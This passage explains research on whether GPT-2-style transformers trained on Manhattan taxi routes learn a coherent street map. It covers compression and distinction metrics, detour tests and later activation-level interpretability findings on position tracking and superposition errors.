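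A network has a boundary of its own. Given records *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to *q*₁ and *q*₂, let *B*ₘ(*s*₁, *s*₂) be the continuations that the network accepts after *s*₁ and rejects after *s*₂ only at the last token. Two fractions compare this boundary with the true one:

recall = |*B*(*q*₁, *q*₂) ∩ (*M*(*s*₁) ∖ *M*(*s*₂))| / |*B*(*q*₁, *q*₂)|

precision = |*B*ₘ(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∩ (*L*(*q*₁) ∖ *L*(*q*₂))| / |*B*ₘ(*s*₁, *s*₂)|

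The bars denote the number of members in a set, and ∖ means "but not in". Recall is the share of the states' true differences that the network reproduces. Precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts everything after every record, so its recall is zero for every pair of different states.

When two records lead to the same state, the true boundary is empty, so recall is undefined. Any difference in what the network accepts after them is an error, so precision is 1 if there is no difference and 0 otherwise. The *compression* score is the average precision over many such pairs. The *distinction* scores are the average precision and recall over pairs of records that lead to different states.

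In practice a transformer never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so Vafa and colleagues use a threshold. In their main results, the network *accepts* a continuation if every token in it gets a probability above 0.01.

### Two errors on a small street grid

Suppose a town has eight intersections, with a two-way street between each pair of neighbours:

```
1 — 2 — 3 — 4
|   |   |   |
5 — 6 — 7 — 8
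```

A taxi starts at 1 and is going to 8. The directions "E S" (east, then south) take it through 2 to 6, and "S E" takes it through 5 to 6. Both lead to the same state, so the same continuations are legal, including "E E end" and the roundabout "W E E E end". Suppose the network gives W a probability of 2% after "E S" and 0.5% after "S E", so that it accepts the roundabout continuation only after "E S". This is a compression error, and the pair scores 0.

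For distinction, suppose one taxi is at 2, another is at 3, and both are bound for 5. Each can go west, east or south, so no single turn separates the two states. These are the continuations of up to three tokens that are legal from 2 and not from 3:

| Continuation | Taxi starting at 2 | Taxi starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| E E | reaches 4 | leaves the grid |
| S E E | reaches 8 | leaves the grid |
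| E S E | reaches 8 | leaves the grid |
| W S end | stops at 5 | stops at 6, the wrong place |
| S W end | stops at 5 | stops at 6, the wrong place |

A network that treated both taxis as being at 2 would accept all five continuations after either record. Its next turn would always be legal, but its recall would be 0 because it would reproduce none of the differences.

On a real map, the full boundaries are far too large to compute. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues choose a state at random and get two routes to it by taking two random walks of equal length backwards from its intersection. They sample 30 complete continuations from the network after one route and check every token of those continuations after the other route. The pair fails if any token's probability is at or below the threshold. More samples can only reveal more failures, so the score is an upper bound. To test distinction,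 they list the true boundary for continuations of up to five tokens and estimate the network's boundary from 30 samples.

### From taxi records to training routes

The data come from New York taxi rides in the first three months of 2014. The records give only where each ride began and ended, so Vafa and colleagues had to construct the routes. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, counting each two-way street twice. Each street has one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, which can be any intersection, so there are about 21 million states.

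They built three sets of routes:

- *Shortest paths* (2.9 million routes) follow the shortest way between the two ends of a real ride.
- *Noisy shortest paths* (31 million) do the same on 50 altered versions of the map, in which random delays stand for traffic.
- *Random walks* (91 million) start at a random intersection and take a random street at every step, for up to 100 steps. They use the street map but not the taxi rides.

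Each training sequence lists the origin, the destination, the directions and an end-of-ride token. The networks use the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The shortest-paths model has 12 layers and 89 million weights, and the other two have 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and test data.

The models learned very well by ordinary standards. When they always chose the most probable direction, they produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new origin-destination pairs. The shortest-paths model found the true shortest path in 97% of cases without ever receiving a map or street lengths.

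| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for legal predictions are rounded, and no model was perfect. A linear probe on the last layer suggests that all three trained models represent where the taxi is. But the shortest-paths model treated two routes to the same state alike only a tenth of the time. The random-walk model did so only half the time, even though it almost always separated different states. Treating equivalent routes alike (compression) is therefore a separate ability from telling different states apart (distinction).

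The result depends heavily on the length of the continuations. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token, the random-walk model scored 100% on compression, so its errors came after that token.

### Drawing a map from the routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes imply. They sampled routes for 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and processed them as follows:

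1. Put all the intersections in their true places, with no streets.
2. Follow each route one direction at a time. If a direction matches a real street, add that street.
3. If no street leads that way, invent one. It may end at any intersection within half a mile, and the procedure picks the one from which the most later directions work.
4. Give up on a route if it needs a new street at an intersection that already has four exits, or if it ends in the wrong place.

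The procedure favours the network because it adds a street only when the real map can't account for a direction. Even so, the map for the random-walk model was tangled, with streets labelled north-west that ran east and streets that would need bridges to pass over others.

About 20% of the random-walk model's routes were invalid in this exercise, far more than on pairs like those in training. The procedure could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes, about 700 more than were invalid, so some valid routes must have failed because of invented streets. The number of failures fell to 1,491 when Vafa and colleagues allowed eight exits instead of four, so part of the tangle comes from the way the drawing procedure multiplies errors.

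*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* includes a control map, drawn from valid routes after changing one direction at random in 20% of them. This map looked much more like Manhattan than the one drawn from the network's routes. The paper concludes that the network did not simply have the right map and make a few mistakes in writing out directions.

The control is limited because it imitates only one kind of error. When the researchers change a direction to one that is impossible at that intersection, the later directions still follow the taxi's real route, so the procedure can repair the route with a short false street. A network with a correct map might instead mistake the taxi's position. Its later directions would then fit some other intersection, perhaps several blocks away, and the procedure would draw a long false street to it. The control rules out isolated errors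 in direction as the cause of the tangle, but a network with a correct map could still produce it by occasionally mistaking the taxi's position.

### Detours

In a practical test, Vafa and colleagues forced the taxi off its route. Each network chose the directions, but at every step they had a fixed chance of replacing its choice with another legal one. In a random detour, the replacement was any legal direction. In an adversarial detour, it was the legal direction to which the network had assigned the lowest probability. They ensured that the taxi could still reach its destination within the maximum route length. The table gives the share of valid routes.

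| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
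| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The drop at 1% is the most striking result. Routes in the shortest-paths validation data average about 39 directions, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step puts at least one detour in roughly a third of them. A driver with a map could find another way from wherever a detour led. But about a third of the shortest-paths model's routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

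The random-walk model was far more robust to detours. When detours are frequent, the models rank in roughly the same order as they do on compression and distinction, and Vafa and colleagues take this as support for those scores.

### Unlikely turns and illegal turns

The main objection to compression and distinction is that they treat a low probability as if it meant "illegal". In a network trained on shortest paths, a turn that leads away from the destination can be legal but still get a low probability, because it never occurs in training. The better the network predicts its training routes, the less probability it will give to such turns, regardless of what it represents about the streets.

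Suppose a network has a perfect map of the small grid's eight intersections, all streets are equally long, and the network predicts only shortest routes, splitting its probability evenly when several are tied. For the taxis at 2 and 3, both bound for 5, it rejects the three continuations in the table that go east, because no shortest route from either intersection to 5 goes east. It still separates the taxis by "W S end" and "S W end", so its recall is 2/5 despite its perfect map.

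Precision can be even worse. Suppose the taxi at 2 is going to 8 instead. The network then accepts "E" and "S E" for this taxi but rejects them for the taxi at 3, which should be heading west. These two continuations make up the network's whole boundary, but both are legal from 2 and from 3, so its precision is 0. Vafa and colleagues sampled pairs of states at random from all combinations of intersection and destination, so nearly all their pairs had different destinations, as in this example. The shortest-paths model's low distinction scores are therefore very weak evidence about its map.

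The shortest-paths model's compression score needs a different explanation. Any part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so a perfect predictor would continue in the same way after any two routes to the same state that could both occur in training. But the test uses random walks, and most of them wander in a way that no shortest route would, so training does not determine how they should continue. The network might then follow rules that depend on the latest turns, such as never making a U-turn. In the small grid, going west from 6 is a U-turn after "S E" but an ordinary turn after "E S". Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-paths model did worse on compression at intersections with more two-way streets. They offer no explanation, but one would expect this if the network avoided U-turns, which are possible only on two-way streets.

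For noisy shortest paths, even routes from the training data pose a problem for this test. A route that avoids an obvious street suggests that the street is slow on that version of the map, and a good predictor would use this in later predictions. Two routes to the same intersection can therefore justify different predictions, although the legal continuations are the same.

One might hope to solve all this with a lower threshold, so that unlikely turns count as accepted and only the truly impossible ones do not. Vafa and colleagues tried several, using smaller samples than in their main results:

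| Threshold | Shortest paths: compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Random walks: compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

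The shortest-paths model does not score well on distinction at any threshold. This result is inconclusive because neither wasteful nor illegal turns occur in its training data. Training therefore pushes the probabilities of both towards zero, without teaching the model to rank a wasteful turn above an illegal one. Another version of the test accepts a network's top few directions instead of using a threshold. But half of all intersections have two exits or fewer, so a rule that accepts the top four must often accept illegal turns.

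The objection also applies to the definition of recovery, which requires a network to be able to produce every legal continuation. In their study of chess networks, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point to theoretical results suggesting that training on samples can at best be expected to produce a sound network, one that generates only valid sequences but not necessarily all of them. Researchers still use the 0.01 threshold on shortest-path models, for example in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

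The problem disappears if one can ask a model directly what is allowed. Vafa and colleagues tested eight large language models this way, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far, and the model has to judge whether a further statement is possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough statements to fix the seating. But when two different lists of statements left the same arrangements open, it gave matching answers for only 21% of pairs. The test is strict, since a pair fails if the answers differ on any of five further statements. If such differences were independent, its answers would have differed on about 27% of individual statements, which is still a lot for such a small puzzle. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test involves reasoning in text, so the result provides little evidence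 about street maps.

For the taxi models, the detour test answers the objection better because it uses only the network's most probable direction and has no threshold. A preference for short routes cannot explain driving down a street that doesn't exist or ending the ride in the wrong place, so the collapse of the shortest-paths model is a real failure. But a route with a detour is also unlike anything in that model's training data. The results therefore fit two explanations: the network may have no usable map, or it may have one that it can't apply to unfamiliar routes.

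The random-walk model is a fairer test of compression. Its training routes take every exit with equal probability, so no legal turn is wasteful in itself. The destination still affects which turns are likely, because each route names its end point at the start and a taxi running out of steps has to head there. But the two routes in a compression test have the same length, intersection and destination, so exactly the same continuations are possible after both, with the same probabilities. A perfect predictor of random walks would score 1. The model scored 0.50, and a legitimate preference for some turns over others can't explain the gap.

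How serious the gap is depends on how strict one thinks the test should be. If a continuation has 50 tokens, the 30 samples require 1,500 separate checks, and the pair fails if any check fails. If errors are independent, a failure rate of about one check in 2,000 would fail half the pairs. A drop in probability from 0.011 to 0.009 also counts as a failure. With the threshold at 0.0001, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction scores. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model has an incoherent world model at every threshold. That conclusion is fair if coherence means a perfect score, but harsh for a network that treats equivalent routes alike at all but a tiny fraction of steps.

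Some of the gap also comes from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that a network was still improving after one pass through the random walks, where Vafa and colleagues had stopped. After six passes, an ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression. With random detours at 75% of steps, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% in the 2024 experiment.

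When adversarial detours replaced three quarters of the random-walk model's choices, about half its routes were invalid. The model had trained on tens of millions of aimless routes and every forced turn was legal, so something in the network does go wrong on these routes. Beckmann and colleagues have since argued that the fault is in the network's estimate of the taxi's position, not its map.

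## Whether the taxi model's errors come from a bad map

The 2024 tests could not show whether the random-walk model had learned the wrong streets, or had learned the right ones but sometimes tracked the taxi's position incorrectly. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published an analysis of the model's activations. They conclude that the network's map is very accurate and that its illegal turns come mainly from errors in locating the taxi.

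They call the random-walk model TaxiGPT and use the copy that Vafa and colleagues released. It has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers.

### A direction for each intersection

To find out how the network represents an intersection *v*, Beckmann and colleagues ran training routes through it and saved the residual stream at one layer whenever the taxi was at *v*. They averaged these vectors to get *c*(*v*), then subtracted the average over all intersections, *c̄*:

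*u*(*v*) = *c*(*v*) − *c̄*

The result is a *difference-in-means feature*, the direction in which the activations tend to shift when the taxi is at *v*. This method only takes averages, so it has less freedom to find a pattern that the network doesn't use than a linear probe, which learns whatever weights best separate the intersections.

The researchers read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average activations were closest to the current ones. At layer 18, this method was correct 99.7% of the time on new routes, compared with 98.1% for a linear probe. In a separate sample of 6,000 routes, it was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections. For the worst intersection, it was correct on 77.8% of visits.

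The features also reflect the layout of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the features to predict latitude and longitude, using four fifths of the intersections. It explained 98.8% of the variation in both coordinates among the remaining fifth. For a network with random weights, the figures were 53.4% and 47.4%, perhaps because routes to neighbouring intersections tend to start in the same area. They did not test whether the network uses these coordinates.

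### Moving the taxi inside the network

They did test whether it uses the intersection features, with an edit they call teleportation. The small street grid from the previous section can show how it works:

```
1 — 2 — 3 — 4
|   |   |   |
5 — 6 — 7 — 8
```

A taxi starts at 5, is going to 7, and has made one move, "E", which takes it to 6. Another move east would finish the trip. At layer 11, the researchers change the residual stream *h* at the position of the token "E":

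*h* ← *h* + 1.5 *u*(3) − 1.5 *u*(6)

This removes the feature for 6 and adds the feature for 3. The remaining layers then run as usual. The route from 3 to 7 goes south, so the edit succeeds if the network's top prediction changes from "E" to "S". A taxi at 6 can't go south in this grid, so the network should not predict "S" if the edit has no effect.

On the real map, Beckmann and colleagues tried 24,877 such scenes, covering 4,202 intersections. The edit succeeded in more than half the scenes for 94.0% of the intersections, and in every scene for 65.8%. On average it raised the probability of the correct move from 10.0% to 56.9%. In the 200 scenes used to choose the edit's strength, it succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% using the features of random intersections. Edits using directions from linear probes succeeded at most 59.0% of the time, although the probes identified the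 position almost as well.

These results show that the network uses its representation of the taxi's position to choose a move. But each scene involves only one move to an adjacent destination, so the results are weaker evidence about how the network would continue from the new position on a longer trip.

### Where the streets lead

A map must also contain the streets, so Beckmann and colleagues first checked whether each intersection's representation specifies the legal moves there. They averaged the activations for each intersection at layer 31 and used the network's last step to convert the average into move probabilities. When they counted every move with a probability above 1% as legal, they recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. Always guessing the most common set would be right for 9.6%.

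A network could represent which turns are legal at an intersection without representing where they lead. To test whether this network represents where turns lead, the researchers added the feature for one intersection to the activations, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's feature grew most at the next position. In the small grid, adding the feature for intersection 2 and then giving the move "E" should strengthen the feature for intersection 3. They replaced the rest of the activations in the prompt with averages so that no particular route could supply the answer. Across 8,934 real streets, the feature for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases and was among the five that grew most in 93.3%.

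They also trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict the next intersection from the activations during ordinary routes. On intersections left out of their training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, including for turns the taxi did not take. With shuffled answers, they were right 0.03% of the time.

The probing result could partly reflect geometry. A probe that learned how a typical block north shifts the features could find many of the next intersections, even if the network did not store those particular streets. The steering test avoids this problem because the network itself produces the next position. A smaller network trained on random walks navigates better, but in the same test it put the correct intersection in the top five for only 39.7% of streets. Beckmann and colleagues treat a high score as good evidence of a map and a low score as inconclusive,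 because the test supplies only one earlier position and the network normally uses several. This seems reasonable, but it means the causal evidence about streets comes mainly from one network.

### Keeping track of the position

The network seems to find the taxi from positions it has already computed, rather than by adding up all the moves from the origin. The activations at each token include the feature for the intersection the taxi had reached at that point in the route, and attention can carry these features to later tokens.

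Beckmann and colleagues erased this information from earlier tokens, left the latest move in place, and checked whether they could still read the current position at the latest token. They used routes of 27 to 34 moves.

| Earlier positions kept | Current position read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8% |
| The latest one | 60.0% |
| The latest six | 91.7% |
| The latest twenty | 99.2% |
| All | 99.8% |

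Erasing information about which moves the taxi had made, but leaving the positions, lowered accuracy only to 99.0%. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions made no difference.

The network combines a represented position with a move to get the next position, which is closer to an update rule than anything researchers have shown in Othello-GPT. But eighteen layers are too few for sixty separate updates, so the network must cover several moves at once somewhere, and Beckmann and colleagues don't trace how.

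### A compass for the destination

A route can consist entirely of legal moves and still miss its destination. The random-walk model's training data gives it some information about how to reach the destination, because every training route ends at its stated destination.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted positions on training routes into 16 groups by the direction of the destination from the taxi's current intersection. For each direction θ they calculated an average activation vector μ(θ), after removing differences between intersections. They then combined the averages into two axes:

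*a* = Σ cos(θ) μ(θ)

*b* = Σ sin(θ) μ(θ)

These axes define a plane in activation space, and the angle of a point in it gives the direction of the destination. The researchers call the plane a *goal compass*. At layer 16, the angle was off by a median of 18.1° on new routes. When they set the compass to a direction of their choice and let the network make 12 legal moves, the taxi's overall direction also differed from the chosen one by a median of 18.1°. The street layout allowed routes with a median error of only 1.0°.

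They then removed the compass by erasing the activations' components in this plane at layer 18, and had the network generate complete trips of up to 128 moves. The table shows how many trips visited their destination.

| Shortest distance to the destination, in moves | 3–6 | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Compass removed | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
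| Random plane removed | 100% | 100% | 98% | 94% |

Without the compass, the taxi still followed real streets, with at least 99.5% of moves legal at every distance, but it often missed its destination, especially a distant one. The network therefore uses separate representations to decide which moves are possible and which way to go.

Another direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. An edit along this direction shortened the trips that ended at their destination from 3.72 to 1.26 times the length of the shortest route, but the share of trips that ended there fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. The network can therefore produce fairly direct routes even though it trained only on random ones.

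### How the wrong intersection takes over

If the map is accurate and the network uses it, something else must cause the illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues argue that they come from how the network stores thousands of intersections in a small space.

The features extracted for 4,516 intersections far outnumber the 1,600 dimensions of the residual stream, and just 244 dimensions contain 90% of their variation. The features' directions must therefore overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. The angle between an intersection's feature and the most similar other feature averages 48.1°, while unrelated features would ideally be at 90°.

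Overlap causes interference. Let *w* be the strength of the activations in the direction of the true intersection. Another intersection whose direction has cosine similarity *k* to the true one automatically gets a score of *kw*. The rest of the activations add some amount *r*, which varies from moment to moment. The wrong intersection gets the higher score when

*r* > (1 − *k*) *w*

Suppose *w* is 360. An intersection with *k* = 0.65 needs an *r* above 126 to overtake the true one, and an almost unrelated intersection with *k* = 0.08 needs more than 331. If *w* falls to 171, the unrelated intersection needs only 157. With thousands of candidates, the chance that at least one gets an unusually large *r* is much higher than for any single intersection. A weak position signal therefore makes mistakes, and especially bad mistakes, more likely.

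The signal tends to be weaker when the destination is far away, when the route is improbable, and when many other features are similar to the true one. The destination token itself causes part of the distance effect. When the researchers changed only this token, from a nearby destination to a distant one, the signal weakened in 86.5% of cases. They don't know what purpose this serves, if any. The variable part of the activations also grows as a trip gets longer.

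These problems are worst when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions on routes like those in training meet both conditions. Beckmann and colleagues also generated trips between randomly chosen pairs of points, like those Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map, where the median distance is 32 moves instead of 9. On these trips, 5.4% of positions met both conditions, and they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. Wrongly mapped streets alone would be unlikely to cause this pattern, because a taxi can cross one at any stage of a trip.

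The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what the activations looked like just before each one:

| What the activations showed | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed by clearing the interference |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection scored highest, with a direction related to the true one | 25% | 80% |
| A wrong intersection scored highest, with a nearly unrelated direction | 29% | 63% |
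| The true intersection scored highest, but others were also active | 24% | 90% |
| A signal to give up and end the trip was active | 16% | 74% |

Of the rest, nearly all were unlucky draws, in which the network had given illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%.

For the last column, the researchers removed everything in the 244 dimensions except the contribution of the true intersection, and measured how much of the probability on illegal moves disappeared. This intervention is stronger evidence than the sorting, because the third row's category is very easy to satisfy. An illegal move belongs there if it would be legal at any of about a dozen other highly active intersections. A random intersection allowed the move in 32% of these cases, so if the intersections were independent, about 99% of random sets of twelve would include at least one that allowed it.

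Beckmann and colleagues also produced the errors deliberately. They took 400 positions late in trips where the network had located the taxi correctly, and pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. The strongest push made the top move illegal in 48% of cases, and each of those moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. A push in a random direction made the top move illegal in up to 12% of cases.

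### Why many mistakes do no harm

Mistaking one intersection for another produces an illegal move only if the two allow different moves. If both allow only north and east, the network's next move will be legal at either.

The arrangement of the network's features makes such harmless mistakes more common. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, so *k* is high for these pairs and, by the inequality above, they are the easiest to confuse. When a wrong intersection briefly scored highest without causing an illegal move, it typically allowed the same moves as the true intersection, and the typical similarity between their directions was 0.65. Before illegal moves of the type in the table's first row, the typical similarity was 0.38 and the two intersections shared about a third of their legal moves.

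A legal move also gives the network time to recover, because the taxi's earlier positions are still available and can outweigh one bad estimate. On trips between random pairs of endpoints, a wrong intersection scored highest at 1.52% of steps, and the true one scored highest again within five moves in 67.8% of those cases. To check that the earlier positions matter for recovery, the researchers selected 400 cases in which the network recovered on the next move. When they erased all but the last three positions, it recovered in only 43.5% of them. The same erasure left the network correct in 74% of matching cases with no preceding mistake.

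Similar features also make intersections easier to confuse. Beckmann and colleagues show that confusing similar intersections is less harmful than confusing dissimilar ones. They don't compare this network with one that arranges the same intersections differently, so it is unclear how much the arrangement reduces the total number of illegal moves.

### The 2024 tests again

This account gives a different explanation for each of the three main failures in the 2024 experiments.

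The tangled map came from trips between random pairs, which are much longer than most training trips and more often lead to a weak position signal. The 2024 control did not include errors in the taxi's position. A better control would follow the true map, switch the taxi's assumed position as often as TaxiGPT does, and draw a map from the result. Beckmann and colleagues don't report such a control, so they have shown that position errors could explain the tangle, but not that these errors produce a tangle of that size.

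In the detour test, the position signal did not drop more after a forced turn than after one the network generated itself. The problem builds up over many forced turns because each is the least likely legal turn, which usually leads away from the destination. The taxi ends up far away, late in the trip and on a very improbable route. Positions at least 40 moves into a trip and 20 from the destination made up 32.3% of all positions in the detour test, compared with 0.4% on routes like those in training.

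Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. They could read the correct intersection from the network's activations at the end of both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. A low compression score suggests that the network fails to recognise when two routes have led to the same state, but in these 94 pairs the errors arose later, during the continuations.

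To confirm this, they kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.983 for the nearest destinations and 0.167 for the farthest. Longer continuations, which give a pair more chances to fail, explain only part of the drop. Compression fell from 0.700 for destinations 31–45 moves away to 0.167 for those 61–99 moves away, while the median continuation grew only from 83 to 85 moves. Illegal moves became about eight times as frequent.

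The failures are still a form of incoherence, because the network's predictions depend on which route led to the state. But it is misleading to take a compression score of 0.5 to mean that the network recognises shared states only half the time. The score can also be too high, because two routes to the same state can lead to the same wrong predictions. Early in the training of a smaller random-walk model, compression was 0.404 although only 1.8% of its trips avoided illegal moves.

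As a last test, Beckmann and colleagues gave the model the taxi's true position after every move by adding the correct intersection's feature at layer 11.

| Test | Normal network | True position reinforced | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips between random pairs with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Trips that succeed despite adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
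| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The first row strongly supports their account. If the network had learned the wrong streets, giving it the taxi's location would not have removed two thirds of the trips with illegal moves. The other rows leave more unexplained, since about three quarters of the detour failures remain.

Some of the remaining failures may be position errors, because the edit strengthens the correct feature but doesn't remove the interference, and later layers can add more. Other failures seem to have a different cause. In a separate run of 10,000 trips with detours, 25.6% included an illegal move and another 10.7% stopped in the wrong place. The network has a feature that signals arrival at the destination. On long trips without detours, this feature was active at 93% of correct stops but only 13% of trips that stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. So most early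 stops don't come from the network misclassifying another intersection as the destination. Errors in the map could also contribute, since neither test of the streets gave a perfect score.

### What each paper counts as a failure

The two papers seem to disagree about how often the network fails. For trips between random pairs of locations, Vafa and colleagues found that about 20% of the routes were invalid, while Beckmann and colleagues found an illegal move in 8.5%.

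The figures differ mostly because they include different errors. The 2024 figure includes trips with an illegal move and trips that end in the wrong place, while the 8.5% includes only trips with an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues also report that 81% of trips reached their destination within the limit of 99 moves, so 19% failed, which is almost the same as the 2024 figure. Besides the 8.5% with illegal moves, these failures include the 10.5% of trips that stayed on real streets but stopped too early or ran out of moves.

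Both figures are consistent with the finding that nearly all of the network's moves are legal. If a trip takes 60 moves, one illegal move in about 700 is enough to spoil 8.5% of trips.

The detour results are harder to reconcile. With adversarial detours at 75% of steps, Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that 51% of trips were valid. The 2026 figure, obtained with the original code, is 63.1%. The 2024 result has a standard error of five percentage points, which suggests a sample of about 100 trips, while the 2026 result comes from 1,000. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. The compression scores, 0.50 and 0.524, agree within their margins of error.

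### Models trained on other routes

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the models trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths. For each measurement they used the layer that gave the best result.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
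| Next intersection recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Exact legal-move set recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Trips between random pairs with no illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Trips that succeed despite adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The case for an accurate map therefore applies only to the models trained on random walks. The other two represent direction usably, but their representations of intersections and streets are much weaker. This fits the 2024 results, in which they found excellent routes between ordinary pairs of start and end points but failed after a few detours.

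The table may exaggerate the difference. For the shortest-paths model, a linear probe read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the difference-in-means method, so much of the information about position is present in a form that simple averages miss. Teleportation also uses trips of only two moves, while the shortest-paths model trained mostly on much longer ones. But edits along the probe's directions worked only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits with the averages, so nobody has yet found a representation of position that reliably controls this model's moves.

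*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in transformers trained on four-by-four grids. The intersections had new random names each time, so a network had to work out each map from the route it was given. One network learned to continue random walks, and another learned to give the shortest path between two points after reading a route through the grid.

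Baumgartner and colleagues erased the activations at all earlier direction tokens, such as "EAST", from a chosen layer onwards and checked whether the network could still complete its task. The random-walk network, which had to complete loops of four to twelve moves, almost always failed if the erasure began in an early layer and always succeeded if it began at layer 8 or later. By then it had stored the information it needed elsewhere. Its success resembles TaxiGPT's ability to locate the taxi after the researchers erased its earlier moves. The shortest-path network depended on the direction tokens to some extent at every layer. But the two small networks differed in their tasks and prompts as well as their routes, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

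Other random-walk models show that a network can navigate more reliably without having a better map. Beckmann and colleagues tested a smaller one, with 384 numbers in its residual stream, originally trained as a comparison model for work on next-latent prediction. It did slightly worse than TaxiGPT on teleportation and the street probe, but 96.7% of its trips between random pairs had no illegal move, and it succeeded on 77.5% of trips with adversarial detours. A wrong intersection scored highest at only 0.56% of steps, about a third of TaxiGPT's rate. The model had trained for six passes over the data instead of one, so its better performance may have come from longer training and not its size.

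### An accurate map and the definition of recovery

The detailed study of errors covers only one network, and the paper is a recent preprint that other groups have had little time to check, though its code and network are public. The measurements also come from different layers. Position is easiest to edit at layer 11 and easiest to read at layer 18, and the legal moves are clearest after layer 30. "The map" therefore refers to several related representations, and no single layer shows all of them most clearly.

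Even if every measurement holds up, TaxiGPT does not recover the street map by Vafa and colleagues' definition. That definition depends only on what a network can generate, so a network that takes an illegal turn on 8.5% of trips fails it whatever its activations contain. The 2026 analysis challenges another of the 2024 paper's conclusions, that these failures show the network's internal map is incoherent.

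The cause of the errors matters for predicting and fixing them, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants directions. A network with the wrong streets would need to learn the right ones, whereas TaxiGPT seems to need more practice at keeping track of the taxi late in a trip when the destination is still far away. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding such routes to the training data but have not tried it. If their explanation is right, this should reduce illegal moves even at intersections that the new routes don't visit.

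## Whether models merge states that allow the same moves

The Othello records "F5 F6 D3" and "F5 F6 C4" lead to different boards with the same legal moves. In both games, White has discs on E5 and F6, and Black has discs on D4, D5, E4 and F5. Black's remaining disc is on D3 in one game and on C4 in the other. White can play C3, C5, E3, F4 or G5 in both games. If the training games consist of random legal moves, a perfect predictor gives each of these moves a probability of 1/5 in both games. The predictor could treat the two boards as the same state without making this prediction worse.

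The difference matters one move later. Suppose White plays C3, which flips D4:

| Record | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|
| F5 F6 D3 C3 | B3, C4, E6, F7 |
| F5 F6 C4 C3 | C2, D3, E6, F7 |

B3 is legal only in the first game, where the black disc on D3 closes the line through C3. A network that no longer distinguished the two boards could not determine whether B3 or C2 was legal.

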